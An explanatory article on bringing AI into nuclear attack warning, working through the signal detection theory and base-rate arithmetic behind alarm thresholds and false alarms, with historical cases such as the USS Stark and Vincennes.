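# Base rates and false alarms in AI warning of strategic attack

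## How attack warning works and where AI enters it

Attack warning means detecting that another state is preparing or carrying out a major attack and telling the government in time to respond. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s, against Soviet bombers, and the Soviet Union automated parts of its own early warning from the first decades of the nuclear age. Both countries later turned their systems to detecting missiles, which travel between continents in about half an hour. No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. Governments are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into this work, and analysts disagree about whether it will make false warnings rarer or more dangerous.

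Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is preparing an attack, before it begins. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is already under way, for example that missiles have left their silos. Official usage blurs the two. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which might come minutes or days ahead and probably from intelligence sources. But it also uses the term "strategic" missile warning for the detection of missiles already flying toward North America, which is tactical warning, because "strategic" there describes the weapon.

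### From a sensor to the president

The fullest plain description of the US tactical warning chain is still *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated a run of false alerts. The chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Computers compare the satellite data with the infrared signatures of earlier launches. Some minutes later, ground radars should pick up the missile itself. This cross-check between two sensors that rely on different physics is a basic feature of the design, because a glint of sunlight may look like a launch in infrared but should not appear on radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the same arrangement today under the name "dual phenomenology".

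The 2011 instruction divides the processing into three steps. Detection means picking out a launch from among aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the launch's direction and location to work out whether it threatens anything the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command centers.

People then confer about the data. In 1980 the duty officers at four command posts would open a missile display conference to look at it together. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences,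 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, four threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conferences.

Only the president can order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on launch authority, puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and about half that for missiles from submarines close to the coast. Detection, assessment and the mechanics of launching all take up part of that half hour, so some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the incoming missiles landed would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

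Strategic warning follows a less rigid procedure. An analyst writes an assessment based on satellite photographs, intercepted messages and reports from agents, and superiors decide whether to pass it up. A reviewer quoted by Hayes describes the indicators as mostly non-technical and the timescale as at least hours and days. That leaves time to ask for more evidence, or to respond without firing anything, such as by sending bombers away from their bases.

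### Hits, misses, false alarms and silence

At any point along either path, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an alarm goes off and whether an attack is real.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

Strategic Command calls a report that operators release without an event to justify it a "false report". It calls a failure to report an event they should have reported a "mission failure". Under the instruction, the balance between these errors is adjustable, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders in a theater of war accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because their troops may have very little time to take cover from a short-range missile. Warning of an attack on North America, however, is supposed to be unambiguous, a word that recurs so often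 in the document that Hayes wonders whether the expectation is "misleading if not delusional".

Using the table requires first defining the event to be detected. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be on an unusual course, which led to a threat assessment conference. The warning was a hit if the event is a missile launch, but a false alarm if the event is an attack. Much of the public discussion of AI in warning confuses the two, even though figures for one are of little use in judging the other.

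### Three uses of AI

Computers have sorted warning data since the late 1950s, mostly by fixed rules that people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, calls this rule-based approach "classic AI". Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples for itself, is newer and can enter the warning chain in at least three places.

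One use of AI in attack warning is to sort sensor tracks, which are series of detections that might each be a single moving object. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) is the US Space Force's own account of such a project. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real event.

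That saves operators a lot of work. If the ratio holds, they would review about 1,300 tracks a month, with roughly 240 false ones for each real one. The perfect record on real events is harder to interpret, because at 1,200 to one, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real events, and a perfect score on 83 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.5 percent. The study may have used more real events than that, and the ratio looks rough. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, far more than the five or so a month that the Space Force's numbers imply. "Real" here means a real missile, which could be a test or a rocket in someone else's war, so the study did not measure how well anyone can identify an attack.

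The risk of missing a real missile also depends on what the software does with a track it judges false. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that operators see. But an executive at Northrop Grumman, the contractor, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful object and still show it to the operator, who makes the decision. An operator who sees the flagged object can catch the software's mistake, but if the software discards a real missile, the operator sees the same thing as when there is no missile. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

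Fusion is the wider job of combining many kinds of source into one picture and raising an alert from the whole. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for such a tool in September 2026. According to the solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software should take in live video, satellite imagery, radar, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Its alerts should include confidence scores, the reasoning and the origin of the data.

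Data should be displayed within 5 seconds of arriving, and ideally within 2. (The document calls the 5 seconds a "threshold", which in procurement means the minimum acceptable performance, not the strength of evidence needed for an alarm.) The alerts should also suit three ways of working. With an analyst in the loop, the process waits until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the process runs while a person watches and can stop it. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to another machine.

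This solicitation specifies a number for speed but not for accuracy. DIU set no maximum rate of false alarms, and it listed a record of benchmarked accuracy gains as a feature that would set a bid apart, not as a core requirement. Companies may have to meet stricter tests later, and the project's aim is broader than nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in missile defense, where operators short of interceptors must decide within moments what to shoot at. The text does not assign the tool to the chain that ends with the president.

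Language models, the technology behind chatbots, apply mainly to strategic warning. They can translate intercepts, search thousands of reports, and draft summaries for superiors. Public evidence is thinnest for this use of AI. McDonnell and colleagues judged that the United States was "probably exploring" language processing to help analysts gauge the risk of aggression, but they inferred this because universities and nonprofits were already building models to predict conflict. They thought it very likely that Russia used such tools for translation and data analysis at its national defense management center in Moscow. A mistranslated order or an invented detail would appear as an ordinary sentence in a report rather than as an alarm, and a senior reader would have no radar track to check it against.

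### What is publicly known

The clearest sign of machine learning in a working US missile-warning system is FORGE, new ground software that processes data from the warning satellites. Its developer, SciTec (2025), announced that the Space Force had accepted a major part of it for operations at a Colorado squadron on September 23, 2025. SpaceWar quotes a SciTec director describing "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a dramatic increase in sensitivity, but these are a contractor's claims about its own product. The Space Force's official notice, *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*, promises more accuracy at a faster cadence.

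So far FORGE helps provide the picture of regional theaters. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, expects it to support the squadron responsible for the round-the-clock "no-fail" national mission by early 2027. The Northrop executive argued for false-track software because better sensors are more sensitive and so produce more false tracks. On his account, one piece of machine learning would be removing false tracks that another had helped produce.

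Beyond this, the record is patchy. McDonnell and colleagues searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and could not tell whether the United States had moved beyond classic AI in tactical warning. They judged it very likely that Russia was upgrading its warning radars with AI, and almost certain that the Moscow center already used AI to model the military and political situation. They found no direct evidence that China was pursuing AI for early warning, but put the chance at roughly even. Their research ended in February 2022, before the current generation of language models, so it may understate what all three countries are doing.

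Error rates are the larger gap in the public record. The Strategic Command instruction lists ten measures of effectiveness for theater warning, but censors blacked them out. Hayes notes that no current public data show how many events the US system detects and dismisses in a day. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how machine learning has affected the rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The promise covers warning, because warning informs that decision. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added a policy statement that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic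 Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". These statements leave the decision to a person, but they don't specify how much information software may sort, merge or drop before that person sees it.

### The case for and the case against

Optimists hold that a system better at telling missiles from sunlight can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas making a cruder system more or less easily triggered reduces one but increases the other. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. It could also spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor, which would be useful because technical faults have caused several past false alarms. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) summarizes a body of work arguing that earlier and more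 accurate warning would also give leaders longer to think before they respond.

Pessimists accept that software may be faster but worry about its remaining mistakes. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that neural networks, the usual form of machine learning, reach their answers in ways that are hard to reconstruct. An operator with a few minutes may lack both the time and the information to dispute one. Little data from nuclear crises exists, so a model trained on other crises could misread the signals. Agahi adds that judging whether a launch is a threat, unlike detecting one, takes political and military context that the software may lack. Some scholars cited by Schwartz and Horowitz fear that events will escalate at machine speed before anyone can step in.

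These claims are compatible because one concerns how often a system errs, and the other concerns what its errors are like and how people respond to them. A system could make half as many mistakes as its predecessor and still be more dangerous if the remaining mistakes look convincing and reach the president sooner. It could also make more mistakes and do no harm if operators catch them all. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk and longer decision time among the ways it could lower it. Messmer and Agahi also each argue both sides, and think the outcome depends on how reliable the systems are and what safeguards are in place.

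## Detection accuracy and the choice of an alarm threshold

How often a warning system raises false alarms depends on its accuracy, which is how well it distinguishes an attack from everything that resembles one, and on its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. Better software can improve accuracy but can't determine the right threshold, because that also depends on how bad a false alarm and a missed attack would each be. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime radar work, treats accuracy and threshold separately and gives a formula for the best threshold.

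### Overlapping evidence

Radar operators in the Second World War had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) put the problem in a mathematical form in which an observer sees a voltage that varies over time and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. In this theory, the best receiver computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed voltage is with a signal than without one.

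Psychologists and doctors later applied the theory to their own decisions. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate it with a made-up example about glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. If the doctor lowers the cutoff to 20, he or she will miss fewer sick patients but misdiagnose more healthy ones.

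Warning software might score each day's sensor data and intelligence reports for signs of an attack. Most quiet days would score low and most attacks high, but a large military exercise could also score high, and a well-hidden attack could score low. CREATE (2022), a research center on terrorism risk, describes the same problem with algorithms that pick out air passengers for extra screening. The scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a cutoff.

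### Measuring accuracy separately

Each threshold gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A very strict threshold puts the system at the bottom left, where it almost never raises an alarm. Loosening the threshold moves it up and to the right along the curve. A system that only guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its curve is the diagonal. The more accurate a system is, the further its curve bows away from that diagonal toward the top left corner.

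If both sets of scores follow bell-shaped normal distributions of equal width, one number describes the whole curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The result, pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions in standard deviations.

Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If doctors order more tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 5 percent, they might catch 80 percent of cancers and alarm 20 percent of healthy women. If they lower the cutoff to 2 percent, they might catch 95 percent and alarm 50 percent. But d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64. The doctors are about as good at recognizing cancer as before, and have mainly changed how readily they act on a suspicion.

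A real gain in accuracy can reduce misses without adding false alarms. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists judged breast abnormalities on their own and, months later, with a checklist and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, this help raised their hit rate from 67 to 80 percent. Alternatively, they could have kept the hit rate at 67 percent and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 percent. Optimists about AI in attack warning hope for a similar gain, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to use to reduce misses and how much to reduce false alarms.

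"Percent correct", which people often call accuracy, depends on the base rate as well as on detection accuracy and the threshold. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, imagines a drug test with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, at a company where 2 percent of employees use drugs. The test classifies 95 percent of employees correctly. A test that declared everyone clean would classify 98 percent correctly but detect no drug users.

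Attacks are much rarer than drug users. Suppose that a warning system decides once a day whether to give an alarm, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000 (a figure assumed for the calculation, not an estimate). A system that never gave an alarm would then be right 99.999 percent of the time.

McClelland's drug test has a d′ of about 3.3, which he calls extraordinary. That is well above what doctors achieve when they diagnose appendicitis. Test results for the Space Force's track-sorting software imply a d′ of at least about 2.65 for telling missiles from clutter. Nobody has published a d′ for telling an attack from peace.

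### The best threshold

Suppose some evidence has come in. Write p for the base rate, f₁ for the probability of seeing this evidence if there is an attack, and f₀ for the probability of seeing it if there is none. An alarm is a mistake if there is no attack, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) × f₀ × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake if there is an attack, and its expected cost is proportional to p × f₁ × C_miss. The system should raise the alarm when silence would cost more. Rearranging gives:

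f₁/f₀ > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_miss]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the threshold, which rises when attacks are rarer or false alarms are more costly. Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson and colleagues. Their version counts the benefits of correct decisions separately, while the costs here include them. C_FA is how much worse an alarm is than silence when there is no attack, and C_miss is how much worse silence is than an alarm when there is an attack.

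If the prior probability of an attack, p, is 1 in 100,000 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must be about 100,000 times as probable under an attack as without one to justify an alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about 100. The results below are for two levels of accuracy and assume normal distributions of equal width.

| d′ | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Attacks caught | Average time between false alarms |
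|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | 100,000 | 1% | 58,000 years |
| 6 | Equal | 100,000 | 86% | 6,300 years |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 100 | 49% | 2.3 years |
| 6 | 1,000 times | 100 | 99% | 33 years |

The 1 percent in the top row is surprising because a system with a d′ of 3 is good at telling attack days from quiet ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the attack day 98 percent of the time. But the evidence it receives on a typical attack day is only about 90 times more likely to appear on an attack day than on a quiet one. That evidence raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100, so if a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, the system should almost never raise an alarm.

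Greater accuracy also makes the share of attacks caught depend less on the assumed costs of errors. At a d′ of 3, raising the cost of a miss from equal to that of a false alarm to 1,000 times greater increases the share of attacks caught from 1 to 49 percent. At a d′ of 6, the same change increases it only from 86 to 99 percent. If AI brought such a large gain in accuracy, people who disagree about costs would have less to argue over, although their systems would still have very different false-alarm rates.

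The long intervals in the table are doubtful. Swets and colleagues report that practical thresholds usually lie between likelihood ratios of 1/5 and 5. Ratios of 100 or 100,000 lie far in the tails of the distributions, where the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve and there are few observations to check it. The figure of one false alarm every 58,000 years follows from assuming a bell curve, but a component in a real machine would fail long before then. The calculation is more useful for showing how the quantities depend on each other than for predicting how any particular system will perform.

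### Each response has its own threshold

The same rule has a simpler form once the evidence and the base rate have been combined into a single probability that an attack is happening. Acting is better than not acting when that probability exceeds

C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss)

The harm from a false alarm or a missed attack depends on which action an alarm would trigger. Swets and colleagues note that a decision maker with several possible actions can set several thresholds on the same probability, with higher thresholds for stronger actions. A warning center therefore has no single correct threshold for "an attack".

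Raising readiness, for example by sending bombers away from their bases, may do little harm if the alarm is false, though that depends on how the other side interprets it. If failing to raise readiness before a real attack is 1,000 times worse than raising it for nothing, the threshold is a 1 in 1,001 probability of attack, or about 0.1 percent. The threshold for launching nuclear missiles is much higher. If launching on a false alarm is 100 times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, it is 100 in 101, or about 99 percent.

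The second cost ratio is plausible even for a nuclear attack because C_miss covers only the harm that the response would have prevented. Launching missiles at the attacker's territory does not stop the warheads already in flight, so a state that holds back loses only the difference between retaliating now and retaliating later with whatever survives. This difference may be small for a state with submarines safely hidden at sea. A state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first strike would set C_miss much higher and accept weaker evidence, even with identical sensors.

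On an ordinary day, reaching a 99 percent probability of attack requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A system with a d′ of 3 would produce evidence that strong in only about one real attack in 19,000, while a system with a d′ of 6 would do so in about 62 percent of real attacks. The weaker system could sensibly prompt a call to the bomber bases but could almost never justify a launch by itself. A crisis raises the base rate, so the evidence doesn't need to be as strong. When there is time to wait, further evidence may also raise the probability to 99 percent.

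Software that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" is poorly suited to choosing among responses, because it applies one threshold to all of them. A well-founded probability would allow a different threshold for each response. The confidence scores that the Pentagon's innovation office wants from its planned fusion tool could serve this purpose if, for example, about nine in ten alerts scored at 90 percent are real. Software that drops doubtful tracks before anyone sees them also applies a threshold, and the people choosing the response may not know what it is.

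### Costs that nobody agrees on

The formula requires a ratio between the harm of a false launch and the harm of failing to respond to a real attack. No agreed ratio exists for nuclear decisions, and perhaps none could. A false launch might kill millions of people in another country and start the war that the launching state believed had already begun. Failing to respond might leave a state unable to retaliate, or encourage an attacker who expected hesitation. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Some would add that the harms have no common unit, so no number can express how many times worse one is than the other.

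One way to choose a threshold is to set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many attacks as possible within it. Swets and colleagues describe this as a reasonable goal when people can state the highest rate they will accept. If a government will tolerate one false alarm every ten years, a system with a d′ of 3 would catch about 32 percent of attacks.

This threshold was found without estimating how bad a war would be. By the formula, however, it is optimal only if a miss is about 280 times worse than a false alarm, so a government that thinks the ratio is 10 or 10,000 has a reason to reconsider it. Herzog (2016) found in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in medicine are often unaware of the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or are unable or reluctant to state it.

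Someone who regards the harms as incomparable can object that the ratio of 280 is an artifact of the arithmetic and that no one ever made such a judgment. This is a fair objection to treating the ratio as a government's real values, but a weaker objection to using it as a check. Two officials who choose very different false-alarm rates for the same system and the same response disagree about something, and they can use the ratio to see how far apart they are.

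### The Stark and the Vincennes

Institutions also move their thresholds after a disaster without calmly reconsidering the consequences. McClelland's main military example is a pair of incidents in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War.

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew had known of the aircraft for about an hour. Iraqi pilots had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, neither side in the Iran-Iraq War had attacked a US warship, and Iraq was practically an ally. An operator wanted to radio a standard warning, but the officer in charge said to wait, even after the jet's radar had locked on to the ship. The rules of engagement allowed the Stark to defend itself, but commanders in the Gulf also worried that a ship might rashly shoot down a friendly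 aircraft.

Those 330 missions justified not shooting at the jet on sight, but they were a poor reason not to radio it, since a radio call carries almost no risk. Three days earlier the destroyer Coontz had dealt with another Iraqi jet by requesting identification, turning to bring its weapons to bear and putting a missile on the launcher rail, all without firing. Its crew had a low threshold for steps that were easy to take and reverse. The Stark's crew seems to have applied the caution appropriate to firing to every other step as well. An operator had even switched off the sound of the missile alarm, later saying that it went off too easily, so the alarm's low threshold led to the crew having no audible alarm at all.

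The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer and that both were to leave the service. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

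McClelland thinks the miss likely pushed commanders toward false alarms. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives this view some support. It attributes the revised rules to the Stark incident and lists that incident among 16 factors on which the captain of the Vincennes based his decision to fire.

But the base rate had changed too. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the same airfield, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. An aircraft approaching the Vincennes was therefore more likely to be hostile than one approaching the Stark had been, and the formula gives a more lenient threshold when that likelihood rises, even if nobody has changed their view of how bad each kind of error would be.

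The captain also received worse information than his ship's computers held. Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit what they already expect. The investigation concluded that the captain, who had less than five minutes to decide, might not have fired if he had relied on the computer data alone. In signal detection terms, the crew had lost accuracy, which needs a different remedy from a threshold set too low.

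The two incidents therefore fit McClelland's explanation without proving it. He has firmer evidence from laboratory experiments, in which people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. He suspects that a similar shift took US intelligence from missing the attacks of September 11, 2001 to wrongly claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Different offices may have learned opposite lessons, with terrorism analysts warning too readily and weapons analysts too reluctantly. If so, software that merges their reports would combine warnings that reflect different amounts of evidence.

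Personal incentives can have the same effect as scandal. The US Department of Defense took no disciplinary action over the Vincennes, and the secretary of defense withdrew the one letter of censure that a regional commander had issued. An officer who compared the two cases could conclude that a miss ends careers but a false alarm doesn't necessarily. He might then weigh misses against false alarms quite differently than the country would.

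### Keeping score

McClelland's remedy is for intelligence agencies to score their forecasts. Analysts would attach a probability or a defined category to each forecast, and other researchers would later compare the forecasts with what happened. They could use the hit and false-alarm rates to calculate d′ and the threshold separately. After a failure, an agency could then tell whether a unit was bad at recognizing threats or merely too strict about reporting them. Without such records, the public judges agencies by a few spectacular errors and gives them no credit for the times they were right not to issue a warning.

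He points to fields where measurement seems to have helped. Dutch weather forecasters learned after a year of making probability forecasts that they were overforecasting, and their accuracy improved markedly the next year. In the 1990s, bloodstream infections fell by 31 to 43 percent in the intensive care units of US hospitals that took part in a confidential reporting system. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers who studied the forecasters credited practice as well as feedback, and the hospitals may have had other reasons to improve.

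Intelligence forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts. McClelland found that published National Intelligence Estimates, the US agencies' joint assessments, relied heavily on words such as "could", which no outcome can prove wrong. He also notes that forecasters dislike being scored, and that randomized trials of analytic methods may be nearly impossible, though simulated tournaments might replace them. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) adds that agencies' secrecy limits how far they can examine their own performance, and that their predictions can change events. If a correct warning leads a government to mobilize and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning will count as a false alarm.

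A more basic problem for nuclear attack warning is that there are no attacks from which to calculate a hit rate. A system with no false alarms could be excellent, or its threshold could be so strict that it would miss a real attack. In the table above, the system that detects 1 percent of attacks has the fewest false alarms.

Agencies could instead score warnings of more common events, such as missile tests, mobilizations and smaller invasions. Software would make the record-keeping easier because it can record a numerical score every day, including days when it raises no alarm. The evaluators would need to establish what happened from sources other than the system they are testing, or they would count some of its errors as successes. They would also have to assume that skill at predicting invasions carries over to predicting nuclear strikes.

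## What an alarm means when attacks are rare

When a government receives an alarm, it needs to know the alarm's predictive value, which is the probability that an attack is real given that the alarm has sounded. This depends on the hit rate (how often the system sounds on days with an attack), the false-alarm rate (how often it sounds on days without one), and the share of days on which an attack occurs. When attacks are rare enough, most alarms are false even if the system is excellent.

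### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 1 in 4 is odds of 1 to 3.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a plain alarm, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. To see why, let p again be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of days with both an attack and an alarm is p × h, and the share with an alarm but no attack is (1 − p) × f. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an alarm is real, p/(1 − p) × h/f.

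People often leave out the first factor, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* retells a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail. Most people guess that Steve is a librarian rather than a farmer, although US farmers outnumber librarians by more than 11 to one. The guess is right only if the description is more than 11 times as common among librarians as among farmers. The article also describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce about ten false positives and one true positive, so a person who tests positive has only a 9 percent chance of having the disease.

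### The same alarm in peace and in a crisis

Suppose a warning system raises an alarm on 99 percent of days with an attack and on 0.1 percent of days without one. Its d′ is about 5.4, far above the 3.3 of McClelland's drug test. The likelihood ratio of its alarm is 990, meaning that an alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one.

If the chance of attack on an ordinary day is again 1 in 100,000, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99,999. The alarm raises them to about 1 to 101, so the probability of a real attack is about 1 percent. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, this system would produce roughly 100 false alarms for each real attack.

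| Kind of day | Chance of attack that day | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 50% |
| Crisis with ten times as many false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99 | 9% |

The bottom row is probably the more realistic picture of a crisis, because states move forces and hold exercises, and nervous observers report more of what they see. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, recounts the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. US commanders in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these events might trigger NATO's war plan, which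 then meant one massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets were a flock of swans, and the fighters were escorting the Syrian president. The bomber had crashed from mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

A crisis makes an alarm more likely to be real if it raises the risk of attack by a larger factor than it raises the rate of false alarms. In the bottom row, the risk rises a hundredfold and false alarms tenfold, so the odds that an alarm is real rise tenfold. If both rose a hundredfold, the odds would be the same as in a quiet week. There seem to be no published estimates of either factor for a real warning system.

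Improving the hit rate hardly helps, because catching every attack would raise the likelihood ratio only from 990 to 1,000. False alarms would have to occur less than about once in 270 years for an alarm on an ordinary day to be more likely real than false, and about once in 27,000 years for it to be 99 percent likely to be real.

The absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm. If this system gives no alarm on a crisis day, the probability of an attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, the same as on an ordinary day. That could reasonably reassure a leader, but only if the system really catches 99 percent of attacks, which nobody can check.

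### Which occasions to count

A base rate is the number of attacks divided by the number of occasions, so someone has to decide whether an occasion is a day, a sensor event, a crisis or something else.

At about 6,500 potential missile events a month, Space Force staff would follow about 21 million in 100,000 days. If an attack showed up as a single event, the base rate would be 1 in 21 million instead of 1 in 100,000. The predictive value would stay the same as long as the false-alarm rate was also measured per event. Confusing per-day and per-event rates causes serious errors. Suppose a contractor advertises a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and officials take this to mean 0.1 percent of days. They would expect a false alarm every 2.7 years. If the figure is actually per event, they would get six or seven a month, and only about one alarm in 22,000 would be real.

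If a crisis lasts 30 days and each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, about three out of 100 such crises would lead to an attack. With a 1 percent daily false-alarm rate, about 26 of the 100 would include at least one false alarm.

Deciding which past occasions resemble the present one is harder. Scientific American notes that a positive test is more likely to be correct for a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever than for someone picked at random, because the two belong to different groups. Similarly, September 26, 1983 was a day in the nuclear age, a day of high tension between Moscow and Washington, and a day less than a month after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Each description puts it in a group with a different rate of attack. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution. Narrowing the group makes its cases more like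 the present one but may leave hardly any to count.

Using the same average chance of attack for every day could be badly misleading. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis than to come as a "bolt from the blue". Suppose that one day in 100 is a crisis day with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, and that the chance on every other day is 1 in 100,000. About half of all attacks would come on crisis days. The overall average, about 1 in 50,000, would be double the chance on ordinary days but only one-fiftieth of the chance on crisis days.

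### A rate for something that has never happened

The first US missile-warning radar of its kind, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around October 1, 1960. About 24,000 days have passed since then without a nuclear missile attack on anyone. If the daily chance of attack had been 1 in 8,000, the probability of going that long without one would have been only 5 percent, so 1 in 8,000 is the upper limit on the daily chance by a common statistical convention.

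The record sets no lower limit on the daily chance of an attack, since 1 in 10 million fits it even better than 1 in 100,000. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids an estimate of zero by adding one imaginary attack and one imaginary quiet day to the count. This gives a daily chance of about 1 in 24,000, but that figure comes mostly from the imaginary attack.

These differences greatly affect how likely an alarm is to be real. With a likelihood ratio of 990, an alarm would be real about 11 percent of the time if the base rate were 1 in 8,000, and about 0.01 percent of the time if it were 1 in 10 million. Both figures are far below 99 percent, so a government that requires 99 percent certainty before launching missiles doesn't need to settle the base rate to know that one such alarm on an ordinary day isn't enough.

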